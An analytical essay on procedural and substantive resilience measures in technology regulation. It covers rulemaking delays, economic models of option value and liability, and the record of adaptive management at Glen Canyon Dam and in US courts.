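# Procedural and Substantive Resilience Measures for Governing Fast-Moving Technologies

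## Procedural and substantive measures: what the two terms mean

Resilience measures are legal arrangements for limiting harm from a technology after something has gone wrong, and for recovering from it. Most safety regulation, by contrast, aims to prevent the harm. Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, legal scholars at Arizona State University, divide resilience measures into two kinds. Procedural measures are processes through which an authority detects problems early and changes course, such as a duty to review a rule every five years or a scheme for monitoring a drug already on sale. Substantive measures are resources, backups or means of withdrawal prepared in advance, such as a bond, a stockpile of medicine or a switch that disables a machine.

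### Why rules fall behind technologies

The two terms come from a critique of ordinary regulation that Marchant and Stevens (2017) make in *Resilience*, covering nanotechnology, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence and similar fields. Part of the critique is that regulators may not know enough to assess the risks. They can usually estimate a new chemical's toxicity with models based on its molecular structure, but those models fail for most nanomaterials, whose toxicity also depends on particle size and surface area. Analysts fill gaps in the data with assumptions, which can outweigh the evidence. For dioxins and furans, two families of toxic pollutants, risk estimates based on the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold. Analysts can also miss harms that nobody thinks to look for. Conventional risk analysis did not identify the danger of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage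 the ozone layer.

The rest of the complaint is that rulemaking is slow. To issue a binding rule, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and then publish a final version that can survive a court challenge. Marchant and Stevens write that many major rulemakings take six to eight years.

That figure is less certain than it looks, because Pierce (2012) extrapolated it in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The paper was a reply to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012), which examined the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990. Of 2,718 final rules, most took less than a year from proposal to final text, and the vast majority took less than two. Pierce objected that agencies do most of the work before they publish a proposal, because courts reject a proposal that does not foreshadow the final rule. An earlier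 study of ninety rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. The whole process therefore took about 3.7 times as long as the part after the proposal, and multiplying two years by 3.7 gives a little over seven. But two years was close to the upper limit for Interior's rules. At the same ratio, most of them would have taken less than four years in total.

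Pierce also confines the problem to high-stakes, controversial rules, roughly a hundred a year, and grants that nobody had studied a large sample of them. Direct measurements vary with what people count:

- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed the workplace standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, they took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average.
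- Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, puts the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in 2016.
- The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, from a libertarian think tank, gives a median of 401 days between a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda and its final text. Forty rules, about 11 percent of the sample, took more than five years.

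Seven years seems about right for contested health and safety standards and much too long for the typical rule. Rules for a new and disputed technology are probably closer to the contested standards. Agencies must also repeat the same procedure to revise a rule, which discourages them from trying. Marchant and Stevens borrow a comparison from law professors J.B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman, who liken the present system to a toggle switch that an agency turns on and leaves on, when a complex technology calls for a dial.

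### Four approaches to governing a technology

Marchant and Stevens compare four ways of handling the risks of a technology. In risk analysis, a regulator estimates the likely harm from the available science and reduces it to an acceptable or cost-effective level. Under precaution, the regulator restricts the technology until someone shows that it is safe enough. Both are ex ante approaches, meaning they operate before harm occurs. Marchant and Stevens object to risk analysis because the data are missing in just the cases at issue. Their main objection to precaution is that its advocates rarely count the harm of going without the technology.

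Liability, the duty to pay damages to people one has injured, is ex post, meaning it operates after harm has occurred. It compensates the injured without requiring anyone to predict the harm. But someone with lung damage from carbon nanotubes may struggle to recover damages. Many firms make or use the material, so the victim may be unable to identify the one responsible. When Marchant and Stevens wrote, there were no epidemiological studies with which to convince a court. The illness may also appear decades later, after the manufacturer has closed. A small firm may be judgment-proof, with assets smaller than the harm it caused.

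Resilience, the remaining approach, is also ex post. Marchant and Stevens place all four approaches on a grid, with an example of each. The grid's other axis separates permissive approaches, which let a technology go ahead, from prohibitive ones.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
| **Ex post** | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a crash involving a self-driving car |

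Marchant and Stevens argue largely through examples. An altered flu virus that escaped could do irreversible, catastrophic damage, so they want such research done only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. They put artificial intelligence under resilience because, in 2017, they judged its gravest risks to be distant. Liability fits poorly in the prohibitive column, since in the same article they praise it for not suppressing products that turn out to be harmless and recommend it for self-driving cars because they do not want to impede them. The grid works better as a guide to emphasis than as a strict classification, and they use it that way, expecting most decisions to combine all four approaches in varying proportions.

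### What resilience means

Ecologists have used the word "resilience" since the 1970s for the ability of natural systems to withstand stress, and Renn (2016), in *Inclusive Resilience*, traces its spread from there to social systems and disaster planning. Of its many definitions, the one that matters for law is a system's capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong and to recover from it. Marchant and Stevens illustrate these two parts with an electricity network in a storm, where the first is how few households lose power and the second is how quickly the company reconnects those that do.

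Measures such as a kill switch or a stockpile are ex post only in their use, because somebody has to install or fill them well before the accident. Marchant and Stevens argue that most of the expense falls at the time of use. That probably holds for monitoring linked to a recall, but it is harder to believe of a second cooling system in a power station, which the owner pays for whether or not the first one ever fails. Florin (2016), in *Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks in IRGC's Recommendations*, written for the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, says that building resilience is typically more expensive than conventional mitigation, just as a house designed to float costs more than a flood barrier. It can also make a system perform worse in normal conditions.

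### Where the distinction came from and what it covers

The split between procedural and substantive measures first appeared in work on environmental law. Marchant (2016) uses both terms in *Advancing Resilience through Law*, a four-page contribution to a guide from the same Lausanne centre, and in his bibliography he credits a joint article, then in press, with introducing them. That article appeared the next year as Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience in Environmental Law*. The longer *Resilience* article followed in the UC Davis Law Review in November 2017 and extended the scheme to emerging technologies in general.

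In 2016 Marchant gave three examples of each kind. The procedural ones were periodic review, compulsory action plans, and permission for an agency to suspend a statutory requirement that is backfiring. The substantive ones were insurance or bonds, back-up rules, and the power to recall or inactivate a product. By late 2017 the lists had grown to eight procedural tools and six substantive ones, with "recall or inactivate" split into two. The examples in the table come from the 2017 lists, except that those lists name no particular programme for sunset provisions.

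| Kind | Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Adaptive management | Repeats a cycle of acting, monitoring, assessing and revising | Natural resource management, where the idea began in the 1970s |
| Procedural | Mandatory periodic review | Makes an agency re-examine its rules on a fixed schedule | The EPA's five-yearly review of national air quality standards |
| Procedural | Sunset provision | Ends a programme on a set date unless someone renews it | A programme with a five-year term |
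| Procedural | Mandatory adaptation planning | Makes an organisation plan for adverse outcomes | New York's duty to consider climate change when planning state-funded projects |
| Procedural | Post-market monitoring | Gathers evidence about a product already on sale | Surveillance of drugs and medical devices |
| Procedural | Adaptive product approval | Admits a product early and watches it closely | The European Medicines Agency's Adaptive Pathways pilot, which began with small groups of patients |
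| Procedural | Polycentricity | Lets several semi-independent bodies respond to a problem | Federal and state agencies, insurers and auditors overseeing one technology |
| Procedural | Emergency authority | Lets an agency act without the full rulemaking procedure | Temporary rules on an expedited timetable |
| Substantive | Financial assurance | Secures money for future harm | Funds and insurance that US hazardous waste facilities must hold |
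| Substantive | Back-up regulatory programme | Brings in stricter rules when the main ones fail | Extra requirements for regions that miss US air quality standards |
| Substantive | Post-approval recall | Takes an approved product out of use | Powers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical products |
| Substantive | Redundant system | Supplies a second safeguard if the first fails | Duplicate safety systems in nuclear plants |
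| Substantive | Stockpile | Stores supplies for an emergency | The US Strategic National Stockpile of medicines |
| Substantive | Kill switch | Disables a product that is causing harm | "Suicide genes" in engineered microbes |

Others have made similar distinctions. Renn cites a 2010 framework by Longstaff and colleagues that treats a community's resilience as a function of "resource robustness and adaptive capacity". Substantive measures provide something close to resource robustness, and procedural measures something close to adaptive capacity. Marchant and Stevens's main contribution was to turn a general idea like this into a list of measures a legislature can enact.

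### One product, one fault

An imagined case shows when each kind of measure applies. A small company develops a soil bacterium that breaks down pesticide residue. No trial has revealed that in mild, wet winters the bacterium survives, spreads along ditches and stunts the clover in neighbouring fields.

Before the first sale, the regulator approves the bacterium for only three counties and requires the company to collect reports from growers each season. The company posts a bond. It also builds in a gene that kills the cells when they touch a particular harmless compound, and it stores enough of the compound to treat every field in the three counties. None of this makes the fault less likely, and the bond, the gene and the stored compound are unused.

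In the second spring, growers report poor clover, and monitoring helps the regulator connect the reports with the bacterium. Without monitoring, the link might have taken several more seasons to find, and the problem might have affected a much larger area. The regulator then uses its emergency authority to stop sales within days, whereas an ordinary rule would have taken a year or more.

At that point the substantive measures take over. The company recalls unsold sacks and sprays the stored compound on the affected fields. The clover growers draw on the bond, which pays out even if the company has gone bankrupt. A back-up rule, which the legislature wrote for any released organism that outlives its intended season, automatically forbids new releases unless the developer can show containment. At the scheduled review a year later, the regulator adds a winter survival test to its approval procedure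 and decides whether the product may return in drier regions.

The procedural measures helped with noticing the problem, deciding what to do and learning from it, while the substantive ones took effect between the decision and the recovery. The kill switch might work less well in real life, because the company in this case happened to prepare for the fault that occurred. If the bacterium had passed a gene to a weed, killing the bacterium would not have solved the problem, though the bond would still have paid out. Marchant acknowledged in 2016 that it is hard to design a remedy for a harm nobody has anticipated, and that money is the most generic remedy. Monitoring has a milder version of the same problem, since someone has to choose what to watch.

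### Where the line blurs

Marchant and Stevens define the two categories but give no test for hard cases, and their own list contains several. Under one workable test, a measure is likely procedural if it changes how somebody makes a decision, and likely substantive if it changes what is available once they have made it.

Emergency authority and recall are the clearest problem cases. Marchant and Stevens class the first as procedural and the second as substantive, yet as they describe them, both are legal powers that let an agency act quickly after a product has proved harmful. Under the test, emergency authority stays procedural because it only shortens the route to a decision. How much it shortens the route depends on its terms. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), US agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, 128 of them without first proposing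 them. Of those, 116 were interim final rules, which an agency issues first and takes comments on afterwards, and 12 were direct final rules, which an agency must withdraw if anyone objects. For 82 of the interim rules, the agency invoked "good cause", the legal exception for cases where the usual procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. By contrast, GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had not used its power to issue emergency standards since 1983, because the agency found the evidence that the statute requires too hard to assemble.

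Product recall has a procedural part and a substantive part. The authority to order a recall is procedural. For years the FDA had strong powers before approval and weak ones afterwards, and it usually had to name a dangerous product publicly and hope that the manufacturer would withdraw it. The resources that make an order effective are substantive in the plain sense. They include sales records, a way of reaching users, and a replacement for people who depend on the product. A country could have the authority without the resources, or the resources without the authority. As of 2017, according to Marchant and Stevens, the US Department of Agriculture lost all authority over a genetically modified crop once it had approved the crop for commercial growing, so it could not have ordered a recall even with perfect records of every field.

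Conversely, a compulsory response plan can be a procedural measure with a substantive result. Marchant and Stevens list adaptation planning as procedural, and they include in it a company's emergency plan for a product that escapes its control. Writing the plan and revising it every few years is a process. But if the plan commits the company to train a crew and rent a warehouse of equipment, it produces prepared capacity, which is the purpose of substantive measures. By this test, the measure is procedural if all that exists on the day of the accident is a document that settles who decides what.

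Sunset clauses and back-up rules are harder to classify because they share a mechanism. Both change the law automatically when a condition is met, which is a date for a sunset clause and a failure for a back-up rule. Marchant and Stevens class the sunset clause as procedural and the back-up rule as substantive, and the test gives this some support. A sunset clause forces a new decision but leaves its content open, whereas a back-up rule sets out a stricter regime in advance. But a back-up rule also takes the decision to tighten regulation out of the agency's hands, and anyone who thinks that is its main virtue could reasonably call it procedural.

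The outer boundary of resilience is also unclear. Marchant and Stevens concede in a footnote that damages that make an injured person whole look much like resilience. A compulsory bond brings liability and resilience even closer, since it often exists to ensure that a liability claim gets paid. Redundancy overlaps with prevention. If a backup pump starts when the first one fails, the plant's neighbours suffer no harm, so whether the backup limited an accident or prevented one depends on whether the pump failure counts as the accident.

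## What formal models predict

The clover example shows both kinds of measure at work but not how much either is worth. Economists have built models that partly answer that question. A 1974 model puts a value on the ability to change a decision later, which is what procedural measures provide. A 1986 model explains why a firm with few assets takes too little care, and so why a legislature might require a bond or insurance in advance. The numbers in the worked examples are small and round so that the arithmetic is easy to check, and they don't describe any real technology.

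### The value of a rule that can change

Suppose a regulator thinks a new technology is unsafe with probability 0.3. A strict rule causes society a loss of 40 if the technology is safe, because people miss out on its benefits, and no loss if it is unsafe. A permissive rule causes a loss of 100 if the technology is unsafe and none if it is safe. If the regulator has to choose one rule permanently, the strict rule is better, because its expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28, compared with 0.3 × 100 = 30 for the permissive rule.

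A regulator could instead start with the permissive rule and tighten it on learning that the technology is unsafe. If it tightens the rule after a fifth of the harm has occurred, the expected cost is 0.3 × 20 = 6, a saving of 22. If it does so after four fifths of the harm, the expected cost is 24, a saving of only 4. If all the harm comes at once, tightening achieves nothing, the expected cost is 30, and the regulator should have been strict from the start. The saving is also largest when the regulator is most in doubt. If the probability of danger were 0.1, a fixed permissive rule would have an expected cost of only 10, and tightening after a fifth of the harm would save 8.

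The underlying idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a planner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns some fact θ that settles whether the land is worth more developed or preserved. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods and E for an average over the possible values of θ. Preserving now is worth

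B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ)}]

to a planner who expects to learn, because the planner will pick the better use in every case. A planner who ignores the coming information would count only

B₁(preserve) + max{E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)]}.

A planner who chooses after learning more does at least as well on average as one who must choose beforehand, because the average of the best outcomes can never be lower than the best of the average outcomes. The difference in expected outcome is the option value. Fisher stresses that it depends on the planner both learning something by waiting and being free to act on it. Procedural measures also need both, so monitoring without the power to revise a rule has no option value, and neither does a scheduled review with no new evidence to consider.

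The land model favours caution because preserving land keeps options open, whereas the regulator above did well by starting permissive. The results differ because harm and information arrive differently in the two cases. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information comes with time whatever the planner does. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows that the argument for holding back can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

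In the table, the regulator learns the truth a fifth of the way through the technology's life, and the costs of a strict rule build up evenly over time.

| Starting rule | Expected cost if harm builds up evenly | Expected cost if all harm comes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive, tightened if unsafe | 6 | 30 |
| Strict, relaxed if safe; information arrives anyway | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Strict; information comes only from use | 28 | 28 |
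| Release to a tenth of the market, then decide | 5.6 | 8 |

If information arrives even without use, starting strict is slightly better for gradual harm and far better for sudden harm. If it comes only from use, a strict regulator never learns anything and incurs the full 28. Post-market monitoring covers only products that people are using, so Charlier's case is probably more realistic for many new technologies. The limited release does well throughout, which supports the decision to approve the soil bacterium in three counties first. But the last row assumes that a tenth of the users would reveal a fault as quickly as all of them, which would not hold for a rare side effect.

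Irreversibility can also work against caution. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when a rule makes firms buy equipment with only one use. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between periods.

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's version in an experiment that framed the present choice as a portfolio decision and the later one as an investment. The results strongly supported the prediction that people commit less today when they expect more information. Regulators face different incentives, so this is weak evidence about agencies. The prediction that matters for law is that reviewing a rule should be worthwhile when harm builds up slowly and the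 agency actually changes the rule, and should achieve little when the harm is sudden.

### The judgment-proof firm

The power to revise a rule does not help someone already injured by a product whose maker cannot pay. The maker's limited assets also affect how it behaves before the injury. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that a firm treats damages larger than its assets as if they equaled its assets.

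For example, a firm might have assets of 10 and sell a product that could cause harm of 100. Care costs 3 and cuts the probability of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. Care is worth it for society because it lowers the total expected cost from 10 to 5 (3 for the care and 2 for the remaining risk). But the firm can never lose more than 10. It expects to lose 1 without care (10 percent of 10) and 3.2 with care (3 plus 2 percent of 10), so it skips the care.

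Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes, the firm would take care if its assets exceeded 37.5, because the reduction in its own expected losses would then cover the cost of 3. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm owes nothing, the threshold falls to 30. Both figures are well below the possible harm of 100, so liability can induce care even in firms that could not pay in full. Shavell proves more generally that care increases with assets under strict liability, and that a negligence rule brings firms to the efficient level of care at a lower level of assets.

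Such a firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

Suppose the law requires a firm to insure against the full loss of 100. An insurer that can see what the firm does will charge 10 if it is careless and 2 if it is careful. Care costs the firm 3, so being careful costs 5 in total and the firm takes care. An insurer that cannot see what the firm does has to charge a flat premium. The firm then saves 3 by skipping care, so accidents happen 10 percent of the time and the premium settles at 10. Victims now receive the full 100, but they suffer as many accidents as before. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Compulsory insurance can even make a richer firm less careful.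 With assets of 50 and no insurance, the firm would take care to protect its own money, but a flat premium removes that reason.

The outcome therefore depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell suggests that they can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device but may be unable to tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff.

Compulsory cover also affects which firms enter the market. Suppose a product earns a firm 4 before these costs. If the firm is uninsured, it expects to lose only 1, so it sells the product even though the cost to society is at least 5. If it must buy full cover at a premium that reflects the risk, it stays out. If the product earned 7, society would benefit from the firm selling it carefully, but a flat premium of 10 would keep it off the market.

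A legislature could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude people whose activities are worthwhile. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less but would willingly pay the $100,000.

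The model predicts that compulsory cover will reduce accidents where insurers adjust premiums to a firm's behaviour, and that where they don't, it will mainly get victims paid. Natural experiments with bonds and insurance can test this.

### Liability and regulation: substitutes or complements

If liability gives poor firms too little reason to take care, a regulator could require precautions. This requirement could either replace liability or accompany it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

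*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with a uniform safety standard. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms and has to set the same standard for every firm. The standard makes low-risk firms take too much care and lets high-risk firms take too little. Liability lets each firm adjust its care to its own risk, but firms with few assets, or a good chance of escaping a lawsuit, still take too little.

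In Shavell's numerical example, a firm's potential harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator uses only a standard, the best one requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for a firm that could do $55,000 of harm. The table shows the results for different levels of assets and chances of a lawsuit.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard when both apply |
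|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining a standard with liability works better than using either alone, and the regulator can set a lower standard because liability makes the riskier firms exceed it. At $70, the standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last case, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so adding it changes nothing.

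Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also conclude that regulation can correct the failings of liability, and that the best standard is lower when combined with liability than when used alone. Their reason is different. The firms in their model can pay, but they are unsure how much care a court will demand. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But a firm close to the level a court is likely to demand can gain a lot from slightly more care, because it lowers the chance of having to pay for the whole accident. When firms are very uncertain, the weakening effect dominates and they take too little care. When they are only slightly uncertain, they take too much. A minimum standard raises care in both cases, so it helps in the first and makes the second worse. The working-paper version (Kolstad,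 Johnson and Ulen 1987) gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on that article, found that the argument needed a further, mild assumption. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raised the more serious objection that a standard alone could achieve the ideal level of care in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, so the model gives no reason to keep liability. Schmitz also argued that Shavell's result depends on courts setting damages badly. If only half of all victims sue, for example, courts could double the damages. Combining liability and regulation then never helps, as long as all firms are equally wealthy.

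Combining liability with a safety standard becomes useful again if firms differ in wealth. Doubling the damages has no effect on a firm that could not pay the original sum, so the standard has to control poor firms, while liability leads rich firms with risky products to go beyond it. Schmitz adds that joint use would again be unnecessary if the regulator could set different standards for rich and poor firms, but that exempting the rich might violate equal protection. This argument for combining them seems the most convincing for new technologies, where start-ups and multinationals may sell similar products under the same rules. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason, which applies when victims can limit their own exposure and damages cannot fully compensate them, as with death or serious injury.

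In Shavell's and Schmitz's models, combining liability with regulation is useful because each makes up for a weakness in the other. One would be enough if courts could make firms pay for all the harm they cause, or if regulators knew every firm's risk.

### Speed and capacity

Liability and regulation are a different pair from procedural and substantive measures, and none of these papers models a quick decision together with the means to carry it out. The following model is an original illustration, with no published source behind it. A product does harm of 10 a month for 60 months, or 600 in all. A response begins in month *t* and stops a share *s* of the harm from then on, so it saves

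10 × *s* × (60 − *t*).

Procedural measures such as monitoring and emergency authority make *t* smaller. Substantive measures such as a recall system or a stockpile make *s* larger.

| Harm saved | Response stops 25% | Response stops 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Begins in month 48 | 30 | 90 |
| Begins in month 12 | 120 | 360 |

Compared with the slow, weak response, a faster decision saves an additional 90 and greater capacity saves an additional 60. Both together save an additional 330, more than double the sum of the separate gains. A legislature that considers one measure at a time could therefore reject both. Suppose the faster process costs 100 and the extra capacity costs 70. Each would cost more than it saved by itself, but together they would save 330 for 170.

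The size of the joint gain depends on the model's assumption that speed and capacity multiply. This assumption suits resources that sit idle until somebody decides to use them, like a stockpile or a kill switch, but not a backup that works from the first day. If a second layer of containment stops 80 percent of the harm without anyone noticing a problem, only 2 a month gets through. Deciding 36 months earlier, with the weak response, then saves an extra 18 instead of 90. Speed and this kind of backup are therefore substitutes, at least while the backup works, but backups can fail together.

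Bonds are harder to classify because their effect depends on what they pay for. A bond that pays for clean-up raises *s*, because it lets the authority act when the firm has no money, while one that only pays compensation changes who bears the harm without reducing it.

If the model is roughly right, an agency that spots a problem early but has no way to withdraw the product should do little better than one that spots it late. Well-stocked warehouses should also help little if officials take years to open them. Researchers can test both predictions by comparing cases, though few cases will differ in only one respect.

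### What the models leave out

The regulator in the first example knows that the probability of danger is 0.3, but for many new technologies nobody has a defensible figure. The speed and capacity model also treats *s* as known. A kill switch designed for the wrong fault has an *s* of zero, and acting faster does not change that.

The first example also assumes that the regulator tightens the rule as soon as it learns of the danger. GAO found that OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average to issue. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over ten years, and the agency learns the truth after two but needs seven more to change the rule. By then nine tenths of the harm has occurred, and the expected cost is 27. The ability to revise saves only 1, compared with 22 if the agency had acted as soon as it learned the truth.

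Monitoring can also produce false alarms. If it wrongly flags a safe technology as harmful a quarter of the time, and the regulator then tightens the rule for the remaining four fifths of the period, the expected loss rises from 6 to 11.6. That is still far below 28, but a faster system will probably produce more false alarms because it acts on less evidence.

Most of the models ignore the cost of running the system. Shavell's 1983 model of joint use omits it but notes that liability has an advantage because courts act only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) develops the point for the negligence rule. Recall powers share some of that advantage, whereas monitoring costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. The models also leave out politics. Companies and customers who come to depend on a product under a permissive rule will resist a stricter one, so starting permissive may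 make tightening harder than the first example assumes.

Finally, people may take more risks because the measures exist. In the speed and capacity model, the strong response cuts monthly harm by three quarters within a year and leaves total harm of 240 over the 60 months, against 570 with the weak one. If developers released riskier products because they trusted the strong response, initial monthly harm would have to rise from 10 to nearly 24 before the public was worse off. With the faster decision alone, which leaves total harm of 480, a rise to only 12 would cancel the benefit.

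## Adaptive management and periodic review: the record in agencies and courts

The models above assume that an agency learns something after it acts and then changes the rule. Adaptive management is meant to get agencies to do both. American agencies have applied it, at least in name, to rivers, forests and wildlife since the 1980s. Periodic review applies the same idea to ordinary regulations by having agencies reexamine them on a fixed timetable.

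### The cycle at Glen Canyon Dam

Adaptive management comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), C.S. Holling argued that a natural system can absorb disturbance up to a point and then shift abruptly into a different state, which makes its response to management hard to forecast. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, trace the method to a 1978 book by Holling and colleagues, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Holling's group objected to environmental impact analysis, in which an agency forecasts a project's effects before it begins. They wanted managers to define success in advance, measure the results and be willing to change course.

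Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) added deliberate experiment to adaptive management. A manager who sets the same fishing quota every year, for example, never finds out whether the stock could support a larger one, so it can be worth choosing an action partly to learn from it. Ecologists call this active adaptive management. In the passive version, managers learn only from actions they would have taken anyway.

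*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) divides the adaptive management cycle into six steps. The table applies them to Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, which holds back the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon. The dam's reservoir, Lake Powell, has shrunk so much that warm surface water now reaches the turbines. Smallmouth bass from the reservoir probably came through with it, and they began spawning downstream in 2022. They eat the young of the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, responded by mixing cold water from deeper in the lake into the dam's releases.

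| Step | At Glen Canyon Dam |
|---|---|
| Set goals with the people affected | A standing work group, which includes anglers' representatives, advises Reclamation on limiting the dam's environmental damage |
| List several options | Cool the river, catch the bass, flush out a warm backwater, or hang a net at the dam |
| Build a model or experiment to interpret the results | Biologists expect bass to breed once the river passes 15.5°C |
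| Act | The dam released the cold mixture from July to November 2024 |
| Monitor | Biologists looked for young bass and tested the water for DNA |
| Adjust | The 2025 releases were shorter and aimed at a different stretch of river |

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* (2026) reports that officials suspected no new young bass in either year. That is encouraging but hard to interpret. Westgate and colleagues point out that with only one dam and one river, managers have no untreated river for comparison and must ask which of several models best explains what happened. Biologists were also catching bass in recent years, and in 2025 a contractor opened up a backwater where the fish had been breeding.

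In summer 2026 Reclamation stopped the cold releases. Water that bypasses the turbines generates no electricity, and according to the Arizona Daily Star, replacing the lost power had cost more than $20 million over the two years. The federal agency that sells the dam's electricity expected a third year to cost as much as $40 million. Pineda and Peterson (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in May, described the decision as a choice between conservation and customers' electricity bills. The lake was at a record low, close to the level at which the dam can no longer generate power. On August 6 the regional director, Wayne Pullan, told the work group that there would be no cold releases that year and agencies would catch more bass instead. In February he had warned against hoping that a year off would do no harm, because nobody had studied the effects.

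The decision may have been defensible, since the price had risen and the power station was in danger, but it overrode the best evidence the programme had produced. A revisable rule's value depends on somebody acting on what they learn, and here the electricity customers who would have paid for that action had good reason to object. The programme's capacity is also in doubt. Members at a technical meeting in February worried about budget cuts, a federal hiring freeze and limits on volunteers (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026).

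### How many projects complete the cycle

Glen Canyon is one of the better examples of adaptive management. Westgate and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature in October 2011 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation. They read the 316 that emphasised the idea. Only 61 of these claimed to describe an actual project, and they covered 54 projects in total. Quantitative results were available for 27 of the projects, and for 13 of those the results were also compared with an underlying model.

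Westgate and colleagues credit only five of the 13 projects with both monitoring at regular intervals and adjusting practice in response. Glen Canyon is among the other eight. Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less, which is short for a forest or a population of long-lived animals.

Thirteen out of 54 is a fairer comparison than 13 out of 1,336, because most of the articles weren't meant to describe a project. Even that figure measures how often ecologists publish a complete cycle, and a river manager who adjusts water releases every year may never write a paper about it. Another 58 articles described projects in their early stages, some of which may have gone on to finish the cycle. The review also doesn't compare adaptive projects with conventionally managed ones, so it doesn't show whether the wildlife was better off.

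Complete cycles are rare partly because they are expensive. Monitoring has to continue for years, and managers with small budgets tend to carry out projects and postpone learning from them. Ruhl and Fischman call the result "a/m-lite", in which an agency seldom states a testable hypothesis and at worst promises only to respond somehow to whatever happens. Some agencies use the adaptive management label to put off a hard decision.

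### What happened in court

Ruhl and Fischman also studied how agencies fared in court. On May 13, 2010, they searched two legal databases and found 120 federal decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management". They narrowed these to 69 cases that challenged adaptive management of the environment or natural resources, but in most of them the court mentioned the phrase only as background. In 31 decisions the court ruled on whether the adaptive management was legal, and the government lost more than half.

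They consider this a poor record because courts usually defer to agencies, but it may be better than it sounds. If the government lost 16 of the 31, the fewest that would make a majority, it won 48 percent. In a study they cite, the US Forest Service won 57.6 percent of 729 challenges to its management decisions, a rate the government would have matched with three more wins. Some of the losses also had little to do with adaptive management. For example, a federal appeals court rejected a 2004 plan for California's Sierra Nevada forests because of its environmental analysis but upheld the adaptive part.

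Ruhl and Fischman give several reasons for the losses that did concern adaptive management. The vaguest plans were the most likely to fail. Agencies also tried to substitute a promise to adjust later for a finding the law required at the start, such as a finding that a project would not jeopardise an endangered species. Plans covering large areas did better than small ones because they have room for trade-offs between zones and for experiments with a comparison area, and they usually have bigger budgets.

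Marchant and Stevens cite this survey when they write that courts often strike down adaptive measures for violating the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, but it supports a somewhat different conclusion. Its main lessons concern environmental impact statements and the substantive standards in statutes, and Ruhl and Fischman found that judges generally wanted to support adaptive management.

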